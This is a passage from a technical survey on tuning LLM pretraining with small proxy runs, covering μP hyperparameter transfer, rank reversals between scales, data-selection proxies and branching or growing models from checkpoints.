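Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) doubt that a Gaussian process can capture how short and long runs relate. In *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, they tune the data mixture and settings for fine-tuning a language model on a task. They found that with a poor data mixture, accuracy can fall during training, which violates the assumption of steady improvement in freeze-thaw methods. Their method first trains some candidates for the full 1,000 steps and fits a neural network that predicts the final score from the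 first 100 steps. After that, every candidate gets only 100 steps, and ordinary Bayesian optimization treats the prediction error as noise. A budget of 50,000 steps is enough for 50 full runs, or for 20 full runs and 300 short ones. More full runs make the predictions more accurate but leave fewer steps for short runs. They derive the best split by assuming that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of full runs, and report better results than with ordinary and multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization.

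### Why the best learning rate moves with width

Hyperparameters tuned on a small model often do badly on a large one, and the learning rate is the best-known case. A network with one input $x$, $n$ hidden units and one output shows why. Its output is $(V \cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ and $V$ are lists of $n$ weights. Standard initialization gives the entries of $U$ a size of about 1 and those of $V$ a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the output is about the same size as $x$ at any width.

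A training step with learning rate 1 adds $\theta U$ to $V$ and $\theta V$ to $U$, where $\theta$ depends on the error. The output then changes by about

$$\theta\,(U \cdot U + V \cdot V)\,x \approx \theta\,(n + 1)\,x$$

because $U \cdot U$ adds up $n$ squares of size 1. The same learning rate changes the output 16 times as much at width 4,096 as at width 256, and the wide network may diverge. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ prevents this but creates another problem. The $V \cdot V$ term, which is the contribution from training the input weights, shrinks to $1/n$, so in a wide network the input weights hardly learn.

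Maximal update parametrization (μP) sets the scale of each layer separately. In this network, it starts $V$ at size $1/n$, divides the learning rate of $V$ by $n$ and multiplies that of $U$ by $n$. Both terms then equal about $\theta x$ at every width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended the rules to Adam, the usual optimizer for Transformers, which moves every weight by about the learning rate regardless of the size of its gradient. In a model $k$ times as wide as the one the researcher tuned, the rules are:

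| Weights | Starting size (standard deviation) | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings (the input layer) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | Divide by $\sqrt{k}$, as in the standard recipe | Divide by $k$ |
| Output matrix | Divide by $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$ | Divide by $k$ |

The attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, also need a different divisor. A learning rate of 0.004 tuned at width 256 becomes 0.00025 for the hidden matrices at width 4,096 and stays at 0.004 for the embeddings. Mistakes are easy to make, so *Tensor Programs V* recommends training models of several widths for a few steps and measuring the typical size of the values inside them. If that size grows or shrinks steadily with width, the scaling is wrong somewhere.

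In a small image classifier, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 with the standard recipe, but stayed the same under μP. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best rate converges to a nonzero constant as width grows, but only for networks without nonlinear functions, so the evidence for real models is empirical. A small model is useful for tuning only if its best hyperparameters match those of the large model even though its loss is worse. *Tensor Programs V* found that this holds in practice but did not explain why.

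### The GPT-3 test

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The proxy had a width of 256 instead of 4,096 and about 40 million weights, 168 times fewer. Random search tried 350 settings on 4 billion tokens and 117 on 16 billion, while the final run used 300 billion. The search used

$$\frac{0.04 \times (350 \times 4 + 117 \times 16)}{6.7 \times 300} \approx 0.07$$

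of the compute of the final run. Each of the shorter proxies took about 1/12,600 of it. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original hyperparameters, and scored about as well as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion weights on most tasks.

Tuning accounts for only part of that gain. The rerun mistakenly encoded word positions differently from the tuned model. The tuned model also diverged repeatedly until the team switched it to higher numerical precision, which the rerun didn't have. A smaller translation test was better controlled. Five random trials of a model with 40 million weights took the same compute as 64 trials at a quarter of its width, and the researchers repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.00 when they tuned the model directly and 35.33 when they transferred the settings with μP. The lower quartile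 improved more, from 33.62 to 35.27. When they transferred settings with the standard recipe instead of μP, training diverged.

### Depth, run length, batch size and weight decay

The theory behind μP covered only width. *Tensor Programs V* reported that settings also transferred fairly well to other depths, batch sizes and run lengths, above minimums such as width 256 and 5,000 steps. It found that settings for weight decay and other penalties did not transfer. Later work has replaced several of these observations with explicit rules.

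For depth, the usual fix multiplies each layer's output by $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so that a deep model doesn't change too much in one step. Depth-μP sets $\alpha$ to 0.5, and CompleteP sets it to 1. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that the learning rate carried over to other depths with a rule like CompleteP's but not with one like Depth-μP's. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that it carried over with both values. The two papers used different optimizers, and implementation details may also matter. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that CompleteP's inventors saw worse transfer at 0.5, but that the inventors' public code doesn't follow their own recommendation for one of Adam's settings.

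Run length has a larger effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. An earlier fit by Bjorck and colleagues gave exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size. For the proxy with an eighth of the tokens, the square-root rule divides the learning rate by 2.8 for the full run, while the range of exponents gives a divisor between 1.9 and 4.3. Doubling the width also halves the rate for hidden matrices, so under the square-root rule their rate falls by a total factor of 5.7.

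Scaling the batch size with the tokens avoids most of this because the number of steps stays the same. Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw near-perfect transfer this way without changing the learning rate. If only the batch size grows, for example by a factor of four, their rule doubles both the learning rate and the weight decay. They expect the rules to fail at very large batch sizes, and they tested only one shape of learning-rate schedule. When they tried 4,842 schedules at five run lengths, the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best one for a longer run.

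Weight decay transfers when the rule for scaling it accounts for run length. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best weight decay per step is inversely proportional to width. In the rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, it is inversely proportional to the number of steps. The two rules are more similar than they appear, because Qiu and colleagues trained wider models on more tokens. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which μP worked mainly early in training and adjusting the weight decay made it work for longer.

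Good transfer rules let researchers run searches on small models that would take too much compute at full scale. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for 13 types of component in a model with 50 million weights. With the best settings shared by all components, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. After transfer to a model with 1.3 billion weights and about 420 times the compute, the separate settings were still better, but the speed-up was only 27%. They don't know whether the rules transfer imperfectly or the benefit itself fades as models grow. The small-scale search was hard because training diverged abruptly beyond a boundary with a complicated shape. Ordinary random search and Bayesian optimization worked poorly, so they used a random search that stays close to the best settings found so far.

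### New architectures and optimizers

Every new design needs its own scaling rules. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) adapted μP to such a model and found that the best peak learning rate carried over to other widths after 5,000 steps. The best rate still fell with longer runs, as it does in ordinary models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues that varies width, depth, the number of experts and expert size together.

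Muon, SOAP and Shampoo are recent optimizers that transform each layer's whole gradient matrix, while Adam scales each weight separately. Muon already normalizes the size of its updates, so the learning rate for hidden matrices should stay the same as the model widens. Qiu and colleagues point out that large projects have wrongly used Adam's learning-rate scaling for Muon. For some versions of Shampoo, the best learning rate rose with width even under μP, and SOAP failed the check on internal values from the start. The theory assumes that each update changes only a few directions in a very wide network, but at realistic sizes these optimizers change many. Splitting the matrices into blocks of fixed size, or explicitly normalizing the updates, mostly solved the problem.

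Whether the new optimizers looked worth using depended on scaling their settings correctly. Earlier studies disagreed on Muon's speed-up over AdamW (Adam with weight decay). One found about 2-fold for models up to 1.5 billion weights, while another found at most 1.4-fold, falling to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million weights, then used their rules to adjust the settings for models of up to 1.4 billion. All three new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times faster than AdamW. With unscaled settings the advantage quickly disappeared, and with Adam's rules Muon's speed-up fell below 1.1-fold at the largest size.

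Small errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly with compute. If it falls as compute to the power of 0.05, the lowest estimate that Qiu and colleagues cite, a 2% difference in loss equals about 40% more compute. An error in the learning rate does less harm when the loss is nearly flat around the optimum. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found this with Muon on a GPT-2-style model, where the best rate shifted noticeably with width but transferred settings were only slightly worse.

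### Extrapolating from several sizes

A team can measure how a hyperparameter scales, rather than derive it from theory, by finding the best value at several small sizes, fitting a power law and extrapolating to the target size. If the best learning rate is 0.004 for 1 billion tokens, 0.0028 for 2 billion and 0.002 for 4 billion, the fitted exponent is −0.5 and the forecast for 64 billion is 0.0005. This requires a sweep at each small size, but it also captures effects that the theory leaves out. Qiu and colleagues suggest fitting a power-law correction on top of μP when width varies more than tenfold, because in larger sweeps with Adam, μP alone can set the learning rate considerably too high.

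*Tune As You Scale* (2023) presents CARBS, a form of Bayesian optimization that looks for the best performance at each level of compute and searches near the best settings found so far. The tuning runs also provide the data for fitting scaling laws, without extra experiments.

Extrapolation can also compare whole recipes. A team trains each recipe at several sizes, increasing weights and tokens together, and fits a curve of final loss against compute. The formula can be the same as for a learning curve, but here every point comes from a separate, finished run. Suppose two recipes give these losses:

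| Compute per run | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU-hour | 3.000 | 3.060 |
| 4 GPU-hours | 2.760 | 2.795 |
| 16 GPU-hours | 2.592 | 2.596 |
| 64 GPU-hours (extrapolated) | 2.474 | 2.447 |

A has the lower loss at every size the team tested, but each quadrupling of compute gives it only 0.70 times the previous gain, compared with 0.75 times for B. The extrapolation therefore favours B. Seed noise can easily reverse this. If the last measured loss were 0.008 lower for A and 0.008 higher for B, the forecasts would be 2.455 for A and 2.466 for B, which favours A.

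Running a recipe at all three sizes takes 21 GPU-hours, or 1,344 for all 64 candidates, so extrapolation makes more sense for a shortlist. It takes 64 + 160 + 64 = 288 GPU-hours to run all 64 at 1 GPU-hour, the best eight also at 4 and 16, and the one with the best forecast at full scale. That is slightly less than the 320 needed to screen all 64 and run four finalists at full scale, and the shortlist has eight recipes instead of four. However, B may never reach the shortlist because it started behind.

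Such forecasts can be very accurate for a single recipe. Bi and colleagues, cited by König and colleagues, predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights accurately from proxies that used a thousandth of the compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used fitted curves to compare recipes. They trained models of increasing size with and without their rule for run length, and the curve for the models trained with the rule had a lower limiting loss. That limit is the part of the curve furthest from any measurement, so it is weaker evidence than a full-scale run.

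Predicting how one recipe's loss falls with scale is easier than choosing between recipes. König and colleagues write that forecasts break down especially between different recipes, and that several scaling laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Each recipe therefore needs its own fit. A proxy comparison is still a controlled experiment, so with enough runs it measures a real effect of the change at the small size, but more proxies of that size cannot show whether the effect holds at full scale.

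## When small experiments rank ideas wrongly

A rank reversal is a case in which the candidate that wins in the cheap run loses in the full-scale run. It needs only two recipes that respond differently to extra compute. Suppose their final losses after $C$ GPU-hours are

$$A:\; 2.0 + 1.0\,C^{-0.5}, \qquad B:\; 1.8 + 1.6\,C^{-0.5}$$

where each value of $C$ stands for a separate, finished run, with more weights and more tokens as $C$ grows.

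| GPU-hours | Loss of A | Loss of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.400 | A by 0.400 |
| 4 | 2.500 | 2.600 | A by 0.100 |
| 9 | 2.333 | 2.333 | Tie |
| 16 | 2.250 | 2.200 | B by 0.050 |
| 64 | 2.125 | 2.000 | B by 0.125 |
| 100 | 2.100 | 1.960 | B by 0.140 |

Every proxy below 9 GPU-hours ranks A above B. The curves cross where the term that puts B behind, $0.6\,C^{-0.5}$, has shrunk to B's advantage in the limit, 0.2, so $C = (0.6/0.2)^2 = 9$. Because the ratio is squared, the crossing point is very sensitive to B's limit. If that limit were 1.95 instead of 1.8, the curves would cross at 144 GPU-hours, and A would be the right choice for a 64-GPU-hour run.

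Wang and Kanamori (2026) state in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* that the order reverses exactly when the small-scale loser's improvement exceeds the winner's by more than the winner's original lead. Between 1 and 64 GPU-hours, A improves by 0.875 and B by 1.400. The difference of 0.525 exceeds A's original lead of 0.400, so B ends up 0.125 ahead. Extra seeds at 1 GPU-hour would measure A's lead more precisely, but they would give no information about how much more B improves than A.

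### Noise and uneven tuning

Noise can also reverse the ranking of two candidates. If their true losses differ by 0.005 and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.008, a comparison with one seed each picks the wrong candidate about a third of the time. Using sixteen seeds each reduces that to about 4%.

Full-scale results are noisy too, so some apparent reversals are mistakes in the full-scale comparison. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion weights on 25 data sets. At the largest size, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 2 points and one data set is truly a point better than another, the better one will still score lower about 36% of the time when each gets a single full-scale run.

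Tuning hyperparameters at only one scale can produce a false crossing. A candidate may win at the small size because the shared learning rate suits it there, or lose at the large size because nobody adjusted its settings. This may partly explain the disagreement over Muon's speed-up described in the last section. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the speed-up shrinks as models grow, while Qiu and colleagues, who rescaled each optimizer's settings with model size, found that it doesn't. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that most of the gain others had credited to a new weight-decay rule for Muon came from a poorly tuned baseline, but that the small real gain grew with model size.

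Uneven tuning also biases fitted scaling curves. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, reports that researchers have traced disagreements between published scaling laws partly to uneven tuning and to unsuitable warmups in the small runs. Researchers can find out why a ranking changes with size by retuning both candidates at both sizes and repeating the close comparisons. If the order still changes, the curves really cross.

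### Measuring how well a proxy ranks

The usual measure is rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient for $n$ candidates is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s rank in the proxy runs and its rank at full scale. Sign agreement is the share of pairs in which the proxy picks the better candidate. Magnusson and colleagues call it decision accuracy. Without ties it equals $(\tau+1)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's coefficient, so 80% accuracy means a $\tau$ of 0.6, and guessing scores 50%. Regret, applied to a shortlist, is the full-scale gap between the best candidate on the list and the best one overall, so it ignores the rest of the ordering.

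Suppose the proxies rank the 64 candidates of the running example perfectly, except that they put the best one 17th. Spearman's coefficient is 0.994, and the proxies order 2,000 of the 2,016 pairs correctly. But a team that runs only the top four, or even the top 16, at full scale will miss the best candidate. If the proxies instead place the best four correctly and shuffle the other 60 at random, the correlation drops to about 0.18 on average, but the regret is zero because the team still runs the best candidate.

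A high correlation can also come mostly from bad candidates that any proxy would spot. If proxy and full-scale scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation is only about 0.65 within the top tenth of candidates, where a search makes its final choice. A single coefficient for a set that includes some terrible candidates therefore overstates how useful the proxy is for making that choice. Regret doesn't have this problem, but it requires full-scale results for all the candidates. It also depends on the gaps between their scores, so missing the best candidate adds little regret if the runner-up is chosen and scores only 0.002 lower.

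### Repeated data

Some of the best-documented reversals concern how often to repeat scarce data. Wang and Kanamori trained models on a fixed set of 100 million valuable tokens, which made up 80% of the training mix, with web text for the rest. They varied the number of passes through the valuable tokens and let every run finish its own learning-rate schedule. These are the losses on text derived from Wikipedia:

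| Passes | 35 million weights | 80 million weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.005 | 2.905 | −0.100 |
| 36 | 2.941 | 3.044 | +0.103 |

On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of formal mathematics and code, 16 passes beat 8 by just 0.007 at 50 million weights, but 8 beat 16 by 0.104 at 80 million. Noise doesn't explain the flip, because the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.01 for all four combinations of model size and number of passes. At 520 million weights, 8 passes led by 0.524 and 0.509 in two separate experiments with six seeds each. They won in all twelve pairs of runs and used half the tokens.

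Wang and Kanamori used the same learning rate at every size, so their results can't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of a learning rate that suits large models less well. More passes also meant more web text and longer schedules. But a team that reused the small model's best number of passes would have made all these changes together, and its loss would have been much higher. On two other data sets, medical papers and court decisions, using the best number of passes for 80 million weights on a model with 520 million raised the loss by 0.854 and 2.492, respectively.

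Their remedy is to extrapolate the trend across model sizes. For each number of passes, they measure how much its loss exceeds that of the best count at 35, 50 and 80 million weights, then fit a line to this excess against the logarithm of model size. They extend the line to the target size and keep the three counts with the lowest forecasts. They chose both shortlists before training the large models, and each contained the best of the seven counts tested at 520 million weights. Keeping the three best counts at 80 million weights instead gave losses 0.213 and 0.658 higher. They estimate that their rule, including the small runs, would use 65.6% less compute than running all seven counts at full scale.

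Repetition also distorts the results of proxies that keep the model size but shorten the run. A run with a sixteenth of the tokens repeats the scarce data a sixteenth as often, so the data look more useful than they will be in the full run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) keep the number of repeats unchanged by shrinking the data sets by the same factor as the run. They used this method to choose the share of web text in a mix with a small Wikipedia data set. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, the short run's estimate of the best share, on a scale from 0 to 1, was off by 0.85 with the full data sets and by 0.10 with the shrunken ones.

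Shrinking the data sets does not always help. At 30 million weights, it raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55. For the largest model, fitting a line through the best mixes at two run lengths, with the data sets at full size, gave an error of 0.09. This took 19% of the full run's tokens for each mix tested, about three times as many as the single short run.

### Choosing training data

Changing only the learning rate can reverse which of two data sets looks better in a small experiment. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million weights on a filtered web corpus and, separately, on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The first version gave better results at one ordinary learning rate and worse results at a slightly higher one. In practice, a training team tunes the large model for whatever data it receives,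 so Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that small proxy runs should be used to predict the result after that tuning.

A single training step explains why the order can flip. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the validation loss by about

$$-\eta\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c$$

where $a$ measures how well the training data's gradient lines up with the validation data's, and $c$ is the curvature along the step. Take one data set with $a = 1.0$ and $c = 10$ and another with $a = 1.2$ and $c = 50$. The second reduces the loss more at learning rates below 0.01, and the first does so above. The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to train the proxy at a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, so that only $a$ matters.

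The study covered 23 data recipes that differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication, and took more than 20,000 training runs, with the large models tuned separately for each recipe. With standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the small and large models' rankings of the recipes was below 0.75, and the best recipe on a short shortlist could have a loss more than 0.25 above that of the best recipe overall. With very small learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy model.

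A model trained this way barely learns, so its loss mainly reflects how much the training data resemble the validation text. That seems to be enough to rank data sets, but not to compare optimizers, which are meant to make models learn faster. The supporting proof covers only random-feature models, a much simpler kind of network, and the experiments did not include repeated data.

Other studies are more favourable to ordinary proxies. Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million weights to predict which of two data sets would be better for models with 1 billion weights, and were right about 80% of the time. Each small model takes about 2% of the compute of a large one. The 25 data sets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. None of eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes did better for the same compute. A ranking at one size can't be used to predict when two data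 sets' trends will cross, so its good score suggests that crossings seldom mattered. But they also saw trends cross frequently, and found it hard to tell true crossings from noise. All their models used the same settings for every data set, the practice that Wang, Wu and colleagues criticise.

How well small models ranked data sets depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they could rank data sets with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs, but on the reading test BoolQ only the large runs themselves did better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues' explanation is that a test predicts well if scores differ more between data sets than between random seeds. On two programming tests, the small models' accuracy was useless for ranking, but using the probability they gave to the correct answer got about 80% of the choices between data sets right.

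In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained models on ten data distributions and compared their losses on six tests. Small proxy models with 57 million weights generally ranked the distributions much as a model with 760 million did, using 1/175 of the compute. Proxies with 40 million weights used 1/370 of the compute but matched the large model less well on two tests, both question-answering sets. Some proxies predicted the large model's losses well even though they answered questions no better than chance.

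Ten very different data sources are fairly easy to rank, though. Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to pick individual training documents, which is a finer task. The selected data beat random data at every proxy size, but the gain started to fall once the proxy's compute was down to about a quarter of the large model's. A proxy large enough to rank Wikipedia against raw web pages may be much too small for choosing between two filters.

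Similar caution applies to two other encouraging results. *Olmix* (2026) reports that proxy models with at least 15 million weights rank mixtures of training data much as models with 1 billion weights do, with rank correlations above 0.89. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same ranking of optimizers at 124 and 210 million weights, but those sizes are less than a factor of two apart.

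### Predicting reasoning scores

Some abilities are hard to measure in small models. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tracked models as they trained on increasing amounts of the same data. Larger models improved steadily on a mathematics test, while the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights was noisy and fell slightly. Ranking candidate ideas by the small model's score would therefore produce an order determined by noise.

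The alternative, rBridge, measures the probability a small model assigns to each word of a solution written by a much stronger model, instead of having the small model solve the problem. Words to which the stronger model assigned high probability count for more, because they tend to carry the reasoning rather than the formatting. On the 25 data sets of Magnusson and colleagues, rBridge reached 80.8% decision accuracy and needed 100 to 733 times less compute than other scores for the same accuracy. The test covered science and common-sense questions but not mathematics, because mathematics scores are too noisy even at the target size of 1.2 billion weights.

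Koh and colleagues predicted the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion weights from the 1-billion-weight model's score, with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points over six tests. This is limited evidence that the small model can rank data mixtures, because the points they fitted were all stages of training on one mixture. Small and large models both improve with more data, so their scores would agree to some extent even if the small model's score could not distinguish between two mixtures. They tried the fitted relation on only one other data set, at 7 billion weights, because training more models would have taken too much compute.

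### Why proxies cannot validate themselves

König and colleagues treat the step from small to large models as a question of external validity, meaning whether an effect measured in one setting holds in another. They argue that small proxy experiments can't answer this question on their own, however carefully a team runs them.

Predicting losses at a larger size requires assuming how they continue beyond the largest proxy. Several continuations always fit the same results, as the power law and the exponential did in the forecast worked by hand. Testing more proxies within the same range rules out some continuations but leaves others. Abilities that appear only above a certain size are the extreme case, because smaller models provide no results to extrapolate from.

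Checking whether small runs predict the result at a medium size is worthwhile, but an extrapolation can pass this check and still mislead at a larger size. Wang and Kanamori fitted a simple formula to their runs with 35 and 50 million weights. At 80 million weights, it picked the best measured number of passes over the data on both Wikipedia and Proof-Pile-2. At 520 million, it picked 4 passes on Proof-Pile-2 when 8 were better.

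König and colleagues themselves give other replies. Researchers can keep a record of which predictions held, and that record is good for pretraining loss. Theory can support some steps, as μP does for the learning rate, and projects that publish their training recipes and results help other teams. These replies are convincing for familiar changes to familiar recipes. But the record depends on someone having trained the larger models, and it is thinnest for new ideas, which are what researchers are searching for. A team therefore needs fewer large runs, but still needs some.

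Confirming the winner at full scale can also miss a reversal. In the example at the start of this section, a team that confirms A at 64 GPU-hours gets 2.125 but never learns that B would have reached 2.000. To detect reversals, the team has to run a few rejected candidates at full scale. Running one randomly chosen rejected candidate per search would add 64 GPU-hours to the 320 of the two-stage search from the last section. If none beat the winner in 20 searches, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of rejected candidates would beat the winner of their search. Even this check is impossible for the largest models, which a team can train only once. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how to compare methods at that scale, where the evidence has to come from the next size down.

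### Choosing a proxy size

A team with past full-scale results can calibrate its proxies on them. For example, it can rerun eight old candidates at 1, 4 and 16 GPU-hours each, for a total of 168 GPU-hours. It then computes the regret of a shortlist of two at each size and uses the smallest size at which that regret is below the smallest gain it cares about. One set of eight candidates is weak evidence, since a random shortlist of two would include the best candidate a quarter of the time. The team should also calibrate separately for each type of change because, as the results above show, a size that is adequate for comparing web corpora can be useless for choosing a repetition count.

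Without past results, running every candidate at two or more sizes at least shows whether the gaps between them are closing. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for recording research on model architectures, tests each new design at five compute budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest. One run at each budget takes only 1.44 times the compute of the largest run alone. In the first test, the new design uses the baseline's learning rate and batch size, so a design that needs other settings may look worse than it is.

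How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much compute a wrong pick wastes. The two-stage search uses 320 GPU-hours, which is 3,776 fewer than running all 64 candidates at full scale. If it wrongly picks A over B and the team only needs A's loss of 2.125, each 64-GPU-hour run of A wastes about 40 GPU-hours, because B reaches that loss after about 24. The team would have to train the recipe about 95 times before the waste exceeded what the search saved.

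But if the team needs a loss of 2.000, extra compute can't fix the mistake, because 2.000 is A's limit. B is also unlikely to be on the shortlist, since it trails by 0.400 at 1 GPU-hour. Also running all 64 candidates for 4 GPU-hours would show the gap shrinking to 0.100, and extrapolating both curves to 64 GPU-hours would put B ahead. The extra runs take 256 GPU-hours, which brings the search to 576, about a seventh of 4,096.

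## Starting from an existing checkpoint

Proxies save compute by shrinking the run. A team can also save compute on a full-size model by starting from a checkpoint, which skips the training an earlier run has already done. Searches that pause and resume their own runs do this on a small scale. The two other main uses of a checkpoint are to branch many experiments from it and to start a new, usually larger model from its weights.

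### Branching many runs from one checkpoint

Suppose the 64 candidates of the running example differ only in the last quarter of training, for instance in the data the model sees at the end. The first 48 GPU-hours would be the same for all of them, so the team trains that part once and continues from the checkpoint 64 times for 16 GPU-hours each:

$$48 + 64 \times 16 = 1{,}072 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

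Running everything from the beginning takes 4,096. Every branch ends as a full-length run, so the winner needs no confirmation run. The saving depends mostly on how late the candidates diverge:

| Candidates differ in | Trained once | Total for 64 candidates | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last tenth, such as the final learning-rate decay | 57.6 | 467 | 8.8-fold |
| The last quarter | 48 | 1,072 | 3.8-fold |
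| The second half | 32 | 2,080 | 2.0-fold |
| The first step, such as the architecture or the warmup | 0 | 4,096 | None |

The compute saving from branching is at most one divided by the share of training in which the candidates differ, however many there are. If they differ only in the last quarter, the limit is a fourfold saving. Successive halving uses only 256 GPU-hours for the same 64 candidates, but it compares most of them while the learning rate is still high. Candidates that branch late can all finish their learning-rate decay before they are compared.

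Branching therefore suits questions about the end of training, including learning-rate decay, the last data mixture, further training on code or mathematics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It can't answer questions about the tokenizer or the starting weights, because both were fixed before the checkpoint was saved. It can test some architectural changes if the new model can reuse the old weights.

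Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) used branching in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* to measure how loss depends on training length. Their learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and decays at the end. During the constant stretch a run doesn't depend on its planned length, so they trained one long run and gave its intermediate checkpoints short decays of their own. If the decay takes the last tenth of each run, training separate runs of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPU-hours takes 124 GPU-hours in total, while one 64-GPU-hour run with four branches takes 70. The common cosine schedule doesn't allow this, because the learning rate at every step depends on the planned length.

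Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, turned branching into a search method. A population of models trains in parallel with different hyperparameters. At regular intervals, the weakest models copy the weights and hyperparameters of stronger ones, change the hyperparameters slightly and continue training. This produces a schedule for the hyperparameters instead of a single best value for each. Sixteen models in the running example would use 1,024 GPU-hours. Because the copying depends on current scores, the method favors hyperparameters that improve scores early, as halving does.

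### What a shared checkpoint favors

As with shared seeds, comparing branches is less noisy than comparing independent runs, but the result is shown only for the checkpoint they share. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, estimated the noise in some very long runs by repeating only the decay with different seeds. Such repeats measure the noise that arises after the branch point, but not the effect of a different first stage.

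Starting from a checkpoint also favors candidates that resemble the recipe used to train it. The checkpoint's weights and its optimizer's running averages have adapted to the old learning rate, weight decay and data, so a candidate with very different settings needs a period of adjustment that a similar one avoids.

Suppose recipe B would reach a loss 0.010 lower than the old recipe over a full run, and that this advantage builds up evenly, so using B for only the last quarter gains 0.0025. Suppose also that switching to B raises the loss by 0.060 at first and that this penalty halves every 4 GPU-hours. If the last quarter takes 16 GPU-hours, 0.00375 of the penalty remains at the end, so B looks 0.00125 worse than the old recipe.

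A reasonable way to check the ranking is to rerun the best eight candidates from a second checkpoint trained with a different recipe. This takes 176 GPU-hours, including 48 to train the checkpoint, and brings the total to 1,248, less than a third of 4,096. If the ranking changes, the team has to run the contenders from the start. Branching from a checkpoint saved before the learning-rate decay is usually safer, because raising the rate again after it has decayed can itself do damage. Liew and Kato included such checkpoints in their experiments for this reason.

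### Adding width and depth without changing the output

The other use of a checkpoint is as the starting point for a larger model. The classic method, Net2Net, initializes the larger model to compute the same function as the small one, so it starts with the small model's loss.

Net2Net widens a layer by copying hidden units. If a unit feeds the next layer through a weight of 3, two copies with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1.5 contribute the same total. In general, each of $c$ copies gets the original unit's outgoing weights divided by $c$. Attention is slightly more complicated, because rescaling the wrong matrix would change how much each token draws on the others. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, copy whole attention heads unchanged and divide only the weights that combine their outputs.

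Adding depth is easier because each Transformer layer adds its output to a running sum, so a new layer whose output weights are zero leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Many teams instead stack copies of trained layers. This changes the predictions, but the copies already do something useful, and training adjusts them.

An exact copy of a unit receives the same gradients as the original, so the two stay identical, and a layer with twice as many units continues to act like the old one. Adding a little random noise to the new weights gives the copies different gradients, so they can diverge during training.

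When a model is grown from a smaller one, its optimizer state and learning rate matter as well as its weights. Adam sets the size of each step using running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. If a grown model starts with empty averages, Adam's first step moves every weight by about the full learning rate, which can quickly damage trained weights. If the small model has finished its learning-rate decay, the larger one will learn very slowly at the final rate, but a sudden return to the peak rate can undo some of what the small model learned. Growth methods therefore either carry over the optimizer's averages and the position in the learning-rate schedule, or begin again with a warmup.

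### How far a checkpoint can grow

Mallik and colleagues doubt that the larger model has to reproduce the small one's output at all. Their method, shrink-zero-perturb, works on every weight matrix in the same way:

$$\theta_{\text{large}} = 0.4 \times \text{pad}(\theta_{\text{small}}) + \text{noise}$$

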